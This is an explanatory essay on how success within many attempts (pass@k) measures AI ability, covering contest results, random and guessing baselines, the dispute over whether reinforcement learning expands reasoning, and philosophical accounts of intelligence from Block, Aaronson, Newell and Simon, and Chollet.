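o1-ioi scored 213 points, in the middle of the field, with the 50 submissions the contest allows people. With 10,000 submissions, the same model scored 362, enough for a gold medal, because the official judge was now selecting among its submissions. The two scores would give very different impressions of the model if seen separately.

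The last row shows the effect of a better generator. OpenAI's next model, o3, beat the 10,000-submission score with 50 submissions and a much simpler way of choosing them. OpenAI tested it after the contest, on problems that appeared after its training data ended. But one sample from o3 also involved more work than one program from AlphaCode. The model often wrote a slow, simple solution, compared its output with that of its fast solution on small inputs, and fixed any disagreements before answering. Part of the search now happened within each attempt, so counting attempts no longer measures all of the work.

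AI systems have since outscored the human contestants. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) used a similar method of clustering many samples and submitting 50 per problem, but with models that anyone can download. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a score of 439.28 on the 2025 problems with at most 2,000 generations per subtask, just above that year's gold threshold of 438.3, and 507.66 with 5,000. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, September 2026) reports a system that attempted the 2026 contest under the human limits on time, internet access and submissions. It scored 535.4, compared with 498.27 for the best human.

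These newer systems no longer make independent attempts. Nemotron-Cascade 2 generates 40 candidates per round, submits some of them, and adds the judge's verdicts to the next round's instructions. The chance of success can therefore change between rounds, so 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ with a fixed p no longer applies. Ginsburg separates the effects of extra training and of a loop of generating, testing and revising for a smaller model on the 2025 problems. The training raised the model's score from 130 to 291, and the loop then raised it to 468. The two gains are similar in size, but the loop was applied to the model that already had the extra training.

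### Random baselines for code evolution

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, uses feedback differently. It shows a language model some earlier programs, prompts it for improved versions, scores the results automatically, and builds on the promising ones. Researchers call this code evolution, and AlphaEvolve used it to improve several mathematical bounds. In *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a complex method was necessary.

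One study tested two baselines on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. One problem is to fit 26 circles into a square without overlaps so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A candidate is a program that outputs the circles' positions and sizes, which are simple to check. The first baseline samples many programs independently from a model and keeps the best. The second, sequential random search, has the model write 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran, regardless of score, then shows the model those three with their scores and has it write another 20.

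*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reports different results in different versions. In the full paper, which has the latest counts, independent sampling matched or beat AlphaEvolve on two problems and ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind, on four. Sequential search matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four and ShinkaEvolve on six. In one version of the abstract, the sequential baseline matched AlphaEvolve on four problems and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on seven. In another, random sampling matched AlphaEvolve on two and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. Both baselines and ShinkaEvolve had $20 per problem, while AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown and was probably much larger.

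| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Gideoni and colleagues think that much of the success came from the people who set up the problems. Their best evidence is the uncertainty inequality, a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms. Mathematicians had already reduced the search to choosing three coefficients, and AlphaEvolve improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Every other method in the comparison found the same value. The team then rewrote the problem by hand so that the search covered more functions and ran into fewer rounding errors. All the methods they reran, including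 independent sampling, then reached 0.3482, an improvement of 0.0039 compared with AlphaEvolve's 0.0002.

This explanation fits the uncertainty inequality well, but it fits the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one, less well. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 to 593, while the baselines reached only 438, partly because a model starting from scratch tends to build its own arrangement instead of extending a known one. In machine-learning competitions, independent sampling matched or beat a specialized system on only two of ten tasks, while sequential search did so on six. The programs in these competitions almost never ran on the first try, so both baselines needed an extra debugging step.

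By contrast, *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports that random search converged worst in its own comparisons, and that favoring programs with better scores helped on all the tasks. Those comparisons tested one component of ShinkaEvolve, not whether the whole system beats simple sampling at equal cost. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so some of their narrow wins may be luck. But they cite a 2026 project by George Tsoukalas and others in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems, with budgets of hundreds of dollars per experiment.

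Neither baseline was comparable to a typing monkey, because both sampled from Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a strong Google model. "Random" meant only that no score guided the sampling. The experiment kept the generator roughly fixed and changed the search. To support the monkey argument, an experiment would have to keep the search fixed, replace the generator with a blind one, and get similar results. The CodeContests experiment is closer to that test because it used the same search for every model. After 10,000 attempts, Gemma-2B had solved 7.1% of the problems and Pythia had solved none.

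### Wick's reply, measured in bits

*The Infinite Monkeys Aren't Random Anymore*, a 2026 essay by the mathematician Brett Wick from Washington University in St. Louis, compares AI to monkeys typing at random, after an OpenAI system disproved a long-standing conjecture in combinatorial geometry. Wick accepts part of the comparison, since the system evidently generated many candidate arguments and discarded most of them. But he writes that the space a model trained on mathematics searches "has already been bent by everything mathematicians have written", so unlike a monkey, it mostly tries continuations that resemble real arguments.

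Gemma-2B's single-attempt success rate on CodeContests gives a rough measure of how far training shifts a model's output toward correct programs, at least for code. The rate is 0.02%, or one success in 5,000 attempts, which is equivalent to 12.3 bits of search. This average covers problems of very uneven difficulty. If every problem had the same success rate, 10,000 attempts would have solved 86% of them instead of 7.1%. Since all the successes fell on that 7.1%, the model's average success rate on those problems was about one in 355, or 8.5 bits. The hardest of them took perhaps 13 bits.

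A uniform typist has much further to go. Even a program that only reads a line of numbers and prints their sum, `print(sum(map(int,input().split())))`, has 36 characters and takes about 237 bits. Contest problems generally ask for more. One that AlphaCode solved gives two strings and asks whether someone typing the first could end up with the second by pressing Backspace in place of some of the letters. AlphaCode's program has nearly 400 characters. This one does the same job in 138:

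```
for _ in[0]*int(input()):
 a,b=[*input()],[*input()]
 while a and b:
  if a.pop()==b[-1]:b.pop()
  elif a:a.pop()
 print("YNEOS"[b>[]::2])
```

Typing the solution at random would take about 2^909 attempts on average, or 909 bits, counting the line break as a 96th key. AlphaCode's largest budget was a million samples, or about 20 bits. A shorter solution may exist, but it would have to be extremely short for a million random attempts to be likely to find it.

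On the problems it could solve, Gemma-2B was about 8 to 13 bits from a perfect generator, which needs one attempt, and more than 200 bits from the typist. Wick's phrase "astronomical compression" seems fair. By this measure, even a weak model that solves a task once in thousands of attempts has covered most of the distance from the typist to a perfect generator.

A random typist would do only slightly better if it chose whole tokens, as a model does, instead of single characters. AlphaCode's vocabulary had 8,000 tokens, so the chance of picking a given token blindly is 1 in 8,000, or about 13 bits. Gemma-2B's 10,000 attempts would be enough to get roughly one token right, while a ten-token program would take 130 bits. The model's advantage comes from the probabilities it assigns to tokens, which it learned in training.

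The calculation leaves out the 93% of problems that Gemma-2B never solved. Most of those probably need a search longer than 13 bits, but we can't tell from the experiment whether it is 15 or 150. Wick similarly distinguishes problems that can be solved by a new combination of known methods from problems that need an idea found nowhere in the training data, which he thinks no search over existing proofs will produce. That claim is too strong if taken literally, because a model that gives every token some probability also gives some to a proof nobody has thought of. It is more plausible as a claim about how much search is needed, in which case the boundary between the two kinds of problem depends on the model. For example, o1-ioi reached a gold-medal score with 10,000 submissions per problem, and o3 did so with 50.

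## Success within many attempts as a measure of ability

Few people would conclude from those two gold-medal scores that o1-ioi and o3 are equally good at programming. The number of problems a model solves within k attempts depends on both the quality of the attempts and how many it gets, and the number of attempts matters more as k grows. Researchers still use pass@k at large k to measure what a model can do at all, often to find out whether training has taught it anything new.

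### Estimating pass@k

When c of n answers pass, the Codex paper's estimator, 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), is the chance that a random group of k of those n answers contains a success, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains. Substituting c/n for p, the chance that a single answer passes, gives the more obvious formula 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, which *QuestA* (2025) rejects as too inaccurate.

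Suppose one of four answers passes and k is 2. There are six ways to choose two of the four answers, and three include the one that passed, so the estimator gives 0.5. The obvious formula gives 1 − 0.75², or about 0.44. It is equivalent to putting each answer back before drawing the next, so the same failure can come up twice.

The Codex estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. Any particular group of k independent answers fails entirely with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The share of all groups of size k that fail entirely is C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), and its expected value is also (1 − p)ᵏ, even though the groups overlap. The obvious formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, is too low on average, sometimes by a lot. With n = 10, k = 10 and p = 0.1, the true value is 65%, but the obvious formula averages 49%.

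An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. When k equals n, there is only one group of k answers, so a single passing answer decides whether a task counts as solved. *QuestA* draws at least 2k answers per problem to reduce this noise.

The answers also have to be independent attempts at the same task. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on code-writing agents, objects to using the formula with n as the number of test cases in one submission. Those test cases all check the same attempt, and a program that passes only one of ten has not solved the task.

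### Why the limit cannot rank generators

When sampling is unrestricted, a language model gives every token a nonzero probability at every step, so it gives every finite answer a nonzero probability, as does a uniform typist. Since pass@k approaches 1 as k grows whenever a single attempt has a nonzero chance of success, both approach 100% on any set of solvable tasks.

Differences in pass@k between generators can nearly disappear at a finite number of attempts. If one generator solves a task in a tenth of its attempts and another in a thousandth, their chances of solving it at least once in 50 attempts are 99.5% and 4.9%. With 10,000 attempts, their chances differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, even though the first still needs only 3.3 bits of search and the second needs 10.

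With enough attempts, the typist's coverage can even exceed a trained model's. Evaluators often sample with top-p set to 0.95, which drops the least likely tokens at each step, those that make up roughly the last 5% of the probability. Some correct answers may then have zero probability, so the model's coverage can stay below 100% however many attempts it gets, while the typist's approaches 100%. Nobody could run enough attempts to observe this, but if a measure's limit puts a random typist level with or above a trained model, the measure needs a cap on k before it can be used to assess ability.

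### Guessing without reading the question

How large k can safely be depends on how easy the answers are to guess. Yona and colleagues studied this using the 128 MATH problems from Brown and colleagues' study and the same models' answers to them. Their baseline gives every problem the same list of common training-set answers, starting with 2, 1, 3, 6, 5. Of the first hundred answers on the list, 85% are whole numbers.

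This baseline solved 73% of the problems within 1,000 guesses. All eight Pythia models did worse. An even simpler baseline, which guesses 1, 2, 3 and so on, did about as well as the training-set list for roughly the first hundred guesses. After that, the list did better because it also includes common fractions and negative numbers.

The team also tried a mixture, with ten samples from a model followed by guesses from the list. For Llama-3-70B, the strongest model in the comparison, the results at k = 1,000 were:

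| Strategy | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1,000 samples from the model | 97% |
| Ten samples, then 990 guesses | 91% |
| 1,000 guesses | 73% |

Yona and colleagues conclude that models either know an answer or can't do much better than guess, and that ten samples bring most of the benefit. This seems somewhat overstated for the stronger models. The mixture reaches 94% of full sampling's coverage, but much of that comes from guessing from the list. Full sampling solves 24 percentage points more of the problems than guessing alone, and the mixture solves 18 more, so ten samples bring three quarters of the improvement. The other 990 samples cut the unsolved share from 9% to 3%, a difference of about eight of the 128 problems.

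The evidence of guessing is much more direct for the weaker models. The team read ten answers in which Pythia-12B, the best model that fell below the baseline, got the final answer right. The reasoning was wrong in nine of them. In one problem, two cyclists ride toward each other from 13 miles apart, and the task is to find how far one of them has gone when they meet. The model multiplies 2 by 5 for no clear reason, arrives at 10 = 4x, and concludes that x = 5. That doesn't follow, but 5 is the right answer. It is also fifth on the list of common answers, so the baseline solves the problem on its fifth guess.

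Brown and colleagues found sound reasoning behind most of the correct answers they read, but those answers came from a Llama model on easier problems, so both findings can be true.

On a second set of 128 questions, which ask for facts about people, places and works, guessing did even better, and with enough guesses it beat all the models. Guessing was easier here because the baseline used a separate list of answers for each type of question, so for a footballer's position it guessed only positions. One type had 52 different answers in the training set and another had 9,608. Guessing won on the types with the fewest answers and lost on those with the most.

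The baseline also has the advantage of never repeating itself. Yona and colleagues point out that a thousand samples from a model may contain far fewer than a thousand different answers. A method that pushed a model toward more varied answers might beat the baseline by a wider margin.

Both sets of questions have short answers. Yona and colleagues write that the baseline is "not directly applicable" to tasks with longer or free-form outputs, but they expect most of their observations to carry over. They give the example of asking which land mammal has the longest tail, which someone could answer by listing land mammals until they reached the giraffe. Unlike a working program, though, that answer is a single word from a list that anyone could write down.

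A scoring guide in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) uses a similar cutoff. It rates benchmarks from 0 to 3 by how easily an agent could guess the answers. Working code is its example of a 0, which means that guessing correctly is extremely unlikely or impossible. A benchmark gets at least a 2 if guessing would pass 10% of the time or more. By that standard, MATH is fine when a model gets one attempt but a poor choice when it gets a thousand.

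### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Much of the recent progress in AI reasoning comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a task several times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with the models they had started from and concluded that the training had not produced new ways to reason, contrary to what many people had inferred from the gains. Their paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, was a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

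The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters had a solve rate about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

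Suppose, for example, that the base model solves each of ten tasks 10% of the time. Training raises the rate to 90% on seven tasks and lowers it to zero on the other three. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 63%, but the trained model can never solve more than 70% of the tasks. With twelve or more attempts per task, the base model solves more than that on average.

Lucky guesses probably don't explain the result. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on programming problems, where they consider it nearly impossible to pass all the tests by guessing, although the starting models in those experiments had already had some further training and so weren't base models. On mathematics, they read the reasoning for the hardest problems that a model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult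 competition for school students, the figures were five of six and four of six. This check is more lenient than reading ten correct answers at random, since one sound solution is enough however many unsound ones there are, but it is the right way to test whether a model can ever solve the problem properly.

The paper also argues that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. Given enough attempts, the base model solved almost every AIME problem that the trained model solved. It also gave the trained model's solutions a high probability per token, although this test covered only two problems. By contrast, distillation, which trains a small model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised coverage at every k.

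The phrase "already in the base model" is ambiguous, because in one sense a base model already contains every text. Yue and colleagues concede that, given an astronomically large number of attempts, even picking tokens uniformly at random would produce correct reasoning. They respond that the base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is practical to run. That is at most 10 bits of search, so the concession doesn't undermine the experiment, but the conclusion must be stated with a number of attempts.

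### Monkeys against base models

In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter made the same point more sharply, suspecting that at some astronomically high k, monkeys at a keyboard would outperform base models on some tasks. This is correct whenever the total probability of the right answers to even one task is lower under the model than under uniform typing. At very large k, nearly all the remaining failures come from the hardest task, so which generator is ahead depends on that task.

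A typist choosing at random from 100,000 tokens needs about 10⁵⁰ attempts to produce a particular ten-token answer, so nobody will see the typist overtake a base model in practice. But if overtaking another generator at some k proved greater ability, the typist would be more capable than the base model, by the same reasoning that makes the base model more capable than the trained one.

The commenter also gave an example of how far the crossover can move. Say that a base model adds two five-digit numbers correctly 35% of the time, and a trained model does so 99.98% of the time. The base model needs 20 attempts to match that. Now make the task ten separate additions, all of which have to be right. The trained model still succeeds 99.8% of the time, but the base model's rate is 0.35¹⁰, or about 0.0028%. (The comment says 0.0003%, which is ten times too low.) Setting 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ equal to 0.998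 gives

k = ln 500 / 0.0000276 ≈ 225,000

so the base model now needs about 225,000 attempts. Neither model has become any better or worse at addition. The calculation assumes that the ten additions succeed or fail independently and that the trained model gains nothing from extra attempts, and without the second assumption the crossover would come even later.

This seriously weakens the case for treating the crossover as a limit on what training can achieve. Yue and colleagues tested problems that a model could attempt in a single answer. On a longer task, a training method that only made each step more reliable could take a model from practically never succeeding to nearly always succeeding. Whether that counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, but the improvement would matter to an employer who needed ten correct additions.

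Another participant defended the paper's view by distinguishing a neural network from what it has learned. A network trained as a calculator gives every output some probability, so it has a tiny chance of answering "duck" when asked for 2 + 2, but the method of calculation it learned would never produce that answer. On this account, moderately unlikely samples still come from the learned method. At a k of, say, 10¹⁰⁰, a success would come from effectively random outputs and would reveal no more about the model than about an untrained network.

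The distinction seems right, but it would be more useful with a way to tell where one regime ends and the other begins. Bits of search give a rough way to do this. A third commenter took a newer model's answer to a small programming task and measured the probability an older base model assigned to it, which works out at about 1.3 bits per token. Typing uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 16.6 bits per token, so learning accounts for nearly all of the difference between that answer and noise. If a correct answer took a model nearly as many bits as it takes the random typist, there would be little reason to credit the model with it.

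At the same 1.3 bits per token, a 200-token solution comes to 260 bits, so nobody will ever sample that exact text. The base model may well solve the task with different text, but a high probability per token doesn't establish that it would.

### Later evidence on the crossover

Several later papers accept the finding and try to explain it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) calls it "pass@k inversion" and traces the losses to problems that the base model solves only rarely. Problems that the base model never solves have little coverage to lose, but training can eliminate rare successes because it concentrates the model on a few ways of answering.

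The usual training method also has difficulty learning from such problems. It compares each attempt with the average of its group, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If p is 0.001 and a group has eight attempts, fewer than one group in a hundred will contain a success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses this to explain why standard training tends to stay within the base model's range. It argues that training can go beyond that range if something, such as a suitable sequence of tasks, first makes the rewards informative.

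Other results suggest that the finding does not hold in general. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, repeated the pass@k experiments and found that training can extend the set of problems a model solves. They proposed counting an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct.

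In *INFUSER*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on questions that a second model wrote from textbooks. On mathematics, the trained model solved more problems within k attempts than its base model did, for every k up to 128. On BBEH, a set of hard general reasoning tasks, the base model caught up at four attempts and then moved ahead.

Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, trained four small models on several rewordings of each question. At k = 32, both these models and models trained in the standard way beat their base models on all six benchmarks. For the larger Qwen model, average coverage on four mathematics competitions was 57.5% before training, 60.8% after standard training and 66.5% after training with the rewordings. However, these curves stop at 32 attempts, and many of the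 crossovers Yue and colleagues found needed more attempts than that.

Overall, the evidence suggests that the crossover is real and common but not universal. The number of attempts at which it occurs, and whether that number is practical, depend on the training method and the tasks. The earlier result that o3 beat o1-ioi with 1/200 as many submissions doesn't settle the matter, because o3 may have started from a better base model.

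### Measures that discount lucky hits

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep guesses from inflating the score. These methods can give conflicting results, as the example with ten tasks shows. Alongside the two models, the table includes a guesser that picks at random from 30 possible answers, so each attempt at any task has a 1 in 30 chance of success.

| Measure | Base model | Trained model | Guesser |
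|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 10% | 63% | 3% |
| Pass@8 | 57% | 70% | 24% |
| Pass@32 | 97% | 70% | 66% |
| Pass@100 | over 99.9% | 70% | 97% |
| Cover@0.05 | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| Cover@0.2 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Pass@8, normalized against the guesser | 44% | 61% | 0% |
| Pass@32, normalized against the guesser | 90% | 11% | 0% |

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) introduced Cover@tau in *Beyond Pass@k*, an earlier paper with the same short title as the one on code-writing agents. Cover@tau is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least a proportion tau of its attempts. At tau = 0.2, a task counts only if at least 20% of attempts succeed. This threshold excludes the guesser's successes, but also those of the base model, which solves every task in 10% of its attempts.

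The two measures are closely related. Let G(τ) be Cover@tau at the threshold τ. Pass@k is then a weighted average of G over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ G(τ) dτ

At k = 1 the weights are equal, so pass@1 is the plain average of Cover@tau. As k grows, more of the weight is on low thresholds. At k = 100, 99.4% of the weight is below τ = 0.05, so pass@100 depends almost entirely on whether a model solves a task at least occasionally.

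Dragoi and colleagues tested models on a set of probability problems that had only 30 possible answers. The base model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts, but so would random guessing among those 30 answers. Across five kinds of mathematics problems that differed from the training problems, the base model solved 14.9% at tau = 0.2 and 1.1% at tau = 0.8. The best of the trained models solved 33.6% and 23.3%, respectively.

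The choice of threshold still matters. In a separate test on integration problems, one training method led at a threshold of 0.2 and another at 0.8. The threshold also has to be above the guessing rate, since random guessing among 30 answers passes any threshold below 3.3%. Cover@tau also doesn't count rare successes, which may be valuable. If a proof checker accepts one attempt in 10,000, that attempt is still a proof.

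A simpler remedy is to keep k moderate. Le and colleagues recommend values between 2 and 32, arguing that larger ones give flawed reasoning too many chances to reach the right answer by luck. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) reports pass@k only up to k = 8 and still treats it as a measure of whether a model's reasoning ability has expanded. In the table, though, the trained model scores higher than the base model at k = 8 but lower at k = 32. Both values are within the recommended range, so keeping k moderate limits guessing but doesn't remove the need to report the whole curve.

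On multiple-choice questions, even a moderate k is too large for success within k attempts to measure ability. With four options, random guessing succeeds within 32 attempts 99.99% of the time, and trying each option in turn takes at most four. Le and colleagues include GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that normally come with four options, and their best pass@32 on it is 84.9%. If the models saw the usual options, they all scored lower than random guessing would be expected to.

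*MaP* (2025) measured the damage by checking how consistently a model's scores rose during training, on a scale where 1 means they never fell. Allowing 16 attempts instead of one raised this figure from 0.50 to 0.72 on one mathematics or coding test. Allowing four attempts instead of one lowered it from 0.82 to 0.71 on one multiple-choice test and from 0.50 to 0.30 on another. *MaP* therefore uses pass@k only where the model must write out an answer, and *INFUSER* also leaves multiple-choice tasks out of its pass@k comparison.

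Cost comparisons have the same weakness. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) ranks models by the expected cost of getting one correct answer, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. A random guesser with four options is right 25% of the time, so a very cheap one can beat every serious model. The paper's suggestions include charging for failed attempts and requiring the same answer after the options are shuffled.

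Requiring repeated success quickly lowers the chance of passing by guessing. With five options, a random guesser gets ten out of ten right about once in ten million tries, according to *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks* (2025). *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) instead pools the options of related questions. A guesser has a one in 1,024 chance of getting five questions right when each has its own four options. If all 20 options go into one pool and each option can be used only once, the chance falls to about one in 1.9 million.

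The last remedy is to subtract the guessing. Yona and colleagues compute

normalized coverage = (model − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

which is the share of the problems missed by the baseline that the model makes up for. Llama-3-70B's 97% becomes (0.97 − 0.73)/(1 − 0.73), or 89%, and the Pythia models' scores are negative. The formula becomes unstable when the baseline is nearly perfect. At k = 100, the trained model in the example would score about −790%, although it solves seven tasks out of ten very reliably. Normalizing also doesn't settle which k to use, as the last two rows of the table show.

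Evaluators can measure a blind baseline directly if the task allows it. *CogArena* (2026), which tests AI agents on behavioral experiments, ran a script that presses a random valid key on every trial. The script's overall score averaged 31.3 across a hundred sessions, partly because it always finishes the experiment and gets full marks for that. An agent that scored 35 would therefore have done little better than random key presses. An earlier run also led the designers to tighten or replace several criteria that random key presses met too easily.

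For code, the same correction changes almost nothing. Uniform typing and copying old solutions both solve essentially no problems, and when the baseline is zero, normalized coverage equals ordinary coverage. Gemma-2B's coverage on CodeContests therefore stays at 7.1%, whereas guessing from a list of common answers could achieve most of Llama-3-70B's 97% on MATH.

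## Whether a blind search that succeeds has an ability

When we subtract a guesser's score, we assume that its successes are no sign of ability. This is sensible for comparing scores but harder to justify for a single task. Suppose an exhaustive search and a skilled programmer both produce `return~n%2` for the even-number task. The programs are identical, so no test of the code can tell them apart. Step 4 of the monkey argument is the inference that the success doesn't distinguish the search from the programmer either. Whether the two share an ability depends on whether ability is about what a system produces or how it produces it, which philosophers were debating long before AI systems wrote code.

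### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation without thinking. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone types. That view was inspired by the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

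People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, so in Block's thought experiment a huge team of programmers records every one in which the machine's side makes sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next message, the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one and types its fourth. The machine always replies sensibly, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

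Block accepts that the machine has the capacity to converse, but he concludes that intelligence also depends on how a system produces its behavior. He allows that a system could be intelligent without working as people do, as in the case of Martians with very different minds. He claims only that some processes, such as looking up stored replies, are too simple to count as intelligent.

Block says in a note that a lookup machine produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent as one that repeats other people's cleverness. If Borel's monkeys happened to type out the whole table of conversations, nobody's cleverness would be behind the replies, and the machine would still only be looking them up. Block also gives an example in which the cleverness is borrowed. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. He is sure to score one point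 out of two, but this is no evidence that he is good at chess.

By this reasoning, the exhaustive search and the programmer share a capacity to produce the even-number function, but only the programmer need be intelligent.

### How fast the cost grows

One objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, which a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute.

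The reply seems right about definitions, but it doesn't help someone who suspects that an actual system is a lookup table. If a real program can converse sensibly for an hour about anything, it can't be relying on a complete table, because the table would be too large to store.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers a similar table covering every conversation of up to 10²⁰ bits. The table is finite, so anyone who thinks that no computer could pass the Turing test has to argue about the resources it would take. Each extra bit of conversation can double the size of the table, so the table can grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. The resources an efficient program needs might grow only in proportion to that length, or to some fixed power of it.

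Aaronson reports that other writers have used this difference to argue that an efficient program would be intelligent and a table giving exactly the same replies would not. They argue that the table's size is enough to explain how it works, whereas to explain how a compact, efficient program could do as well, we would have to suppose that it represents concepts, learns and reasons. Aaronson calls this "extremely interesting" but declines to take a position.

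Aaronson does apply a similar idea to knowledge. In 2011 the largest known prime number was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. One can write a program guaranteed to find the next prime within a number of steps bounded in advance, yet hardly anyone would call that next prime known. His explanation is that we have an efficient method for working out the digits of the first prime but no provably efficient method for the second. Similarly, a guarantee that exhaustive search will eventually solve a long coding task doesn't mean that anyone knows the solution.

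Block had already considered a definition that requires sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search, and he thought it faced a dilemma. If a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, a slimmed-down lookup machine might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, because human thinking may only postpone it too.

The second half of the dilemma is a problem for programming. Suppose a programmer gets each part of a task right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and the tests check only the finished program. The average number of attempts needed for a task with n parts is then 1/0.99ⁿ, which grows exponentially. But a task with 100 parts takes only 2.7 attempts on average, while typing a particular 100-character program at random takes about 10¹⁹⁸. The programmer's expected number of attempts doubles with every 69 parts,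 while the typist's doubles six or seven times with every character. Exponential growth therefore doesn't rule out skill, and the rate of growth is more informative.

### Less search or less experience

Nearly two decades after comparing their theorem prover with the British Museum algorithm, Newell and Simon described a problem as a test for solutions and a generator of candidates (*Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, 1976). They held that a system shows intelligence to the extent that it makes solutions likely to appear early in the search.

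Their example is a simple equation, such as 7x + 3 = 2x + 18. One could try numbers until one works, which they would not call intelligent. One could instead subtract 2x and 3 from both sides and divide by 5, which gives x = 3 without any wrong guesses. The second method works because the problem has a structure that the solver can use. If solutions were scattered at random among the candidates, no system could be more intelligent than another at finding them, though one might be luckier.

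Newell and Simon also point out that the amount of search is not itself a measure of intelligence. An easy task takes little search by any method, and a hard one may take a lot even with great skill. A natural way to apply their view is to subtract the bits of search a system needs from the bits a blind generator would need on the same task. The difference is the search the system saves by using information about the problem.

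They thought brute force was unlikely to produce good chess, since grandmasters seldom consider more than a hundred branches while programs might examine a million. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching on a scale that no person could. They were wrong about chess, but that doesn't refute their account of intelligence, on which a player who needs far less search to choose an equally good move is more intelligent.

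Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that Deep Blue's victory revealed little about intelligence because skill at one task is the wrong thing to measure. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, and the general ability to learn would have served for many other things. A machine's developers can instead "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or with unlimited training data. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. Each task contributes roughly

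skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

to a system's score, averaged over a range of tasks. Priors are the share of the solution's information that the system has at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Generalization difficulty is the share of the shortest adequate solution that one could not get from the system's initial state and the shortest program that does perfectly in training. Chollet measures all three with Kolmogorov complexity.

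Under the formula, exhaustive search never earns any credit, but oddly, neither does anyone else on the tasks it solves. Suppose a search tries programs from shortest to longest and returns the first that passes the visible tests. If that program also works on new inputs, the generalization difficulty is zero, and the task adds nothing to anyone's score, including a skilled programmer's. If it doesn't work on new inputs, the search has failed.

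The formula does not include computing time, though Chollet says it could be added. According to The Decoder, ARC-AGI-3, the game benchmark that grew out of his work, doesn't count internal computation either. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* bases the score on how many levels a system completes and how many actions it takes compared with people. The Decoder explains that this efficiency is squared, so a system that takes ten times as many actions as the human baseline would get about 1% of the credit. Blind search does badly because every experiment in the game uses up an action.

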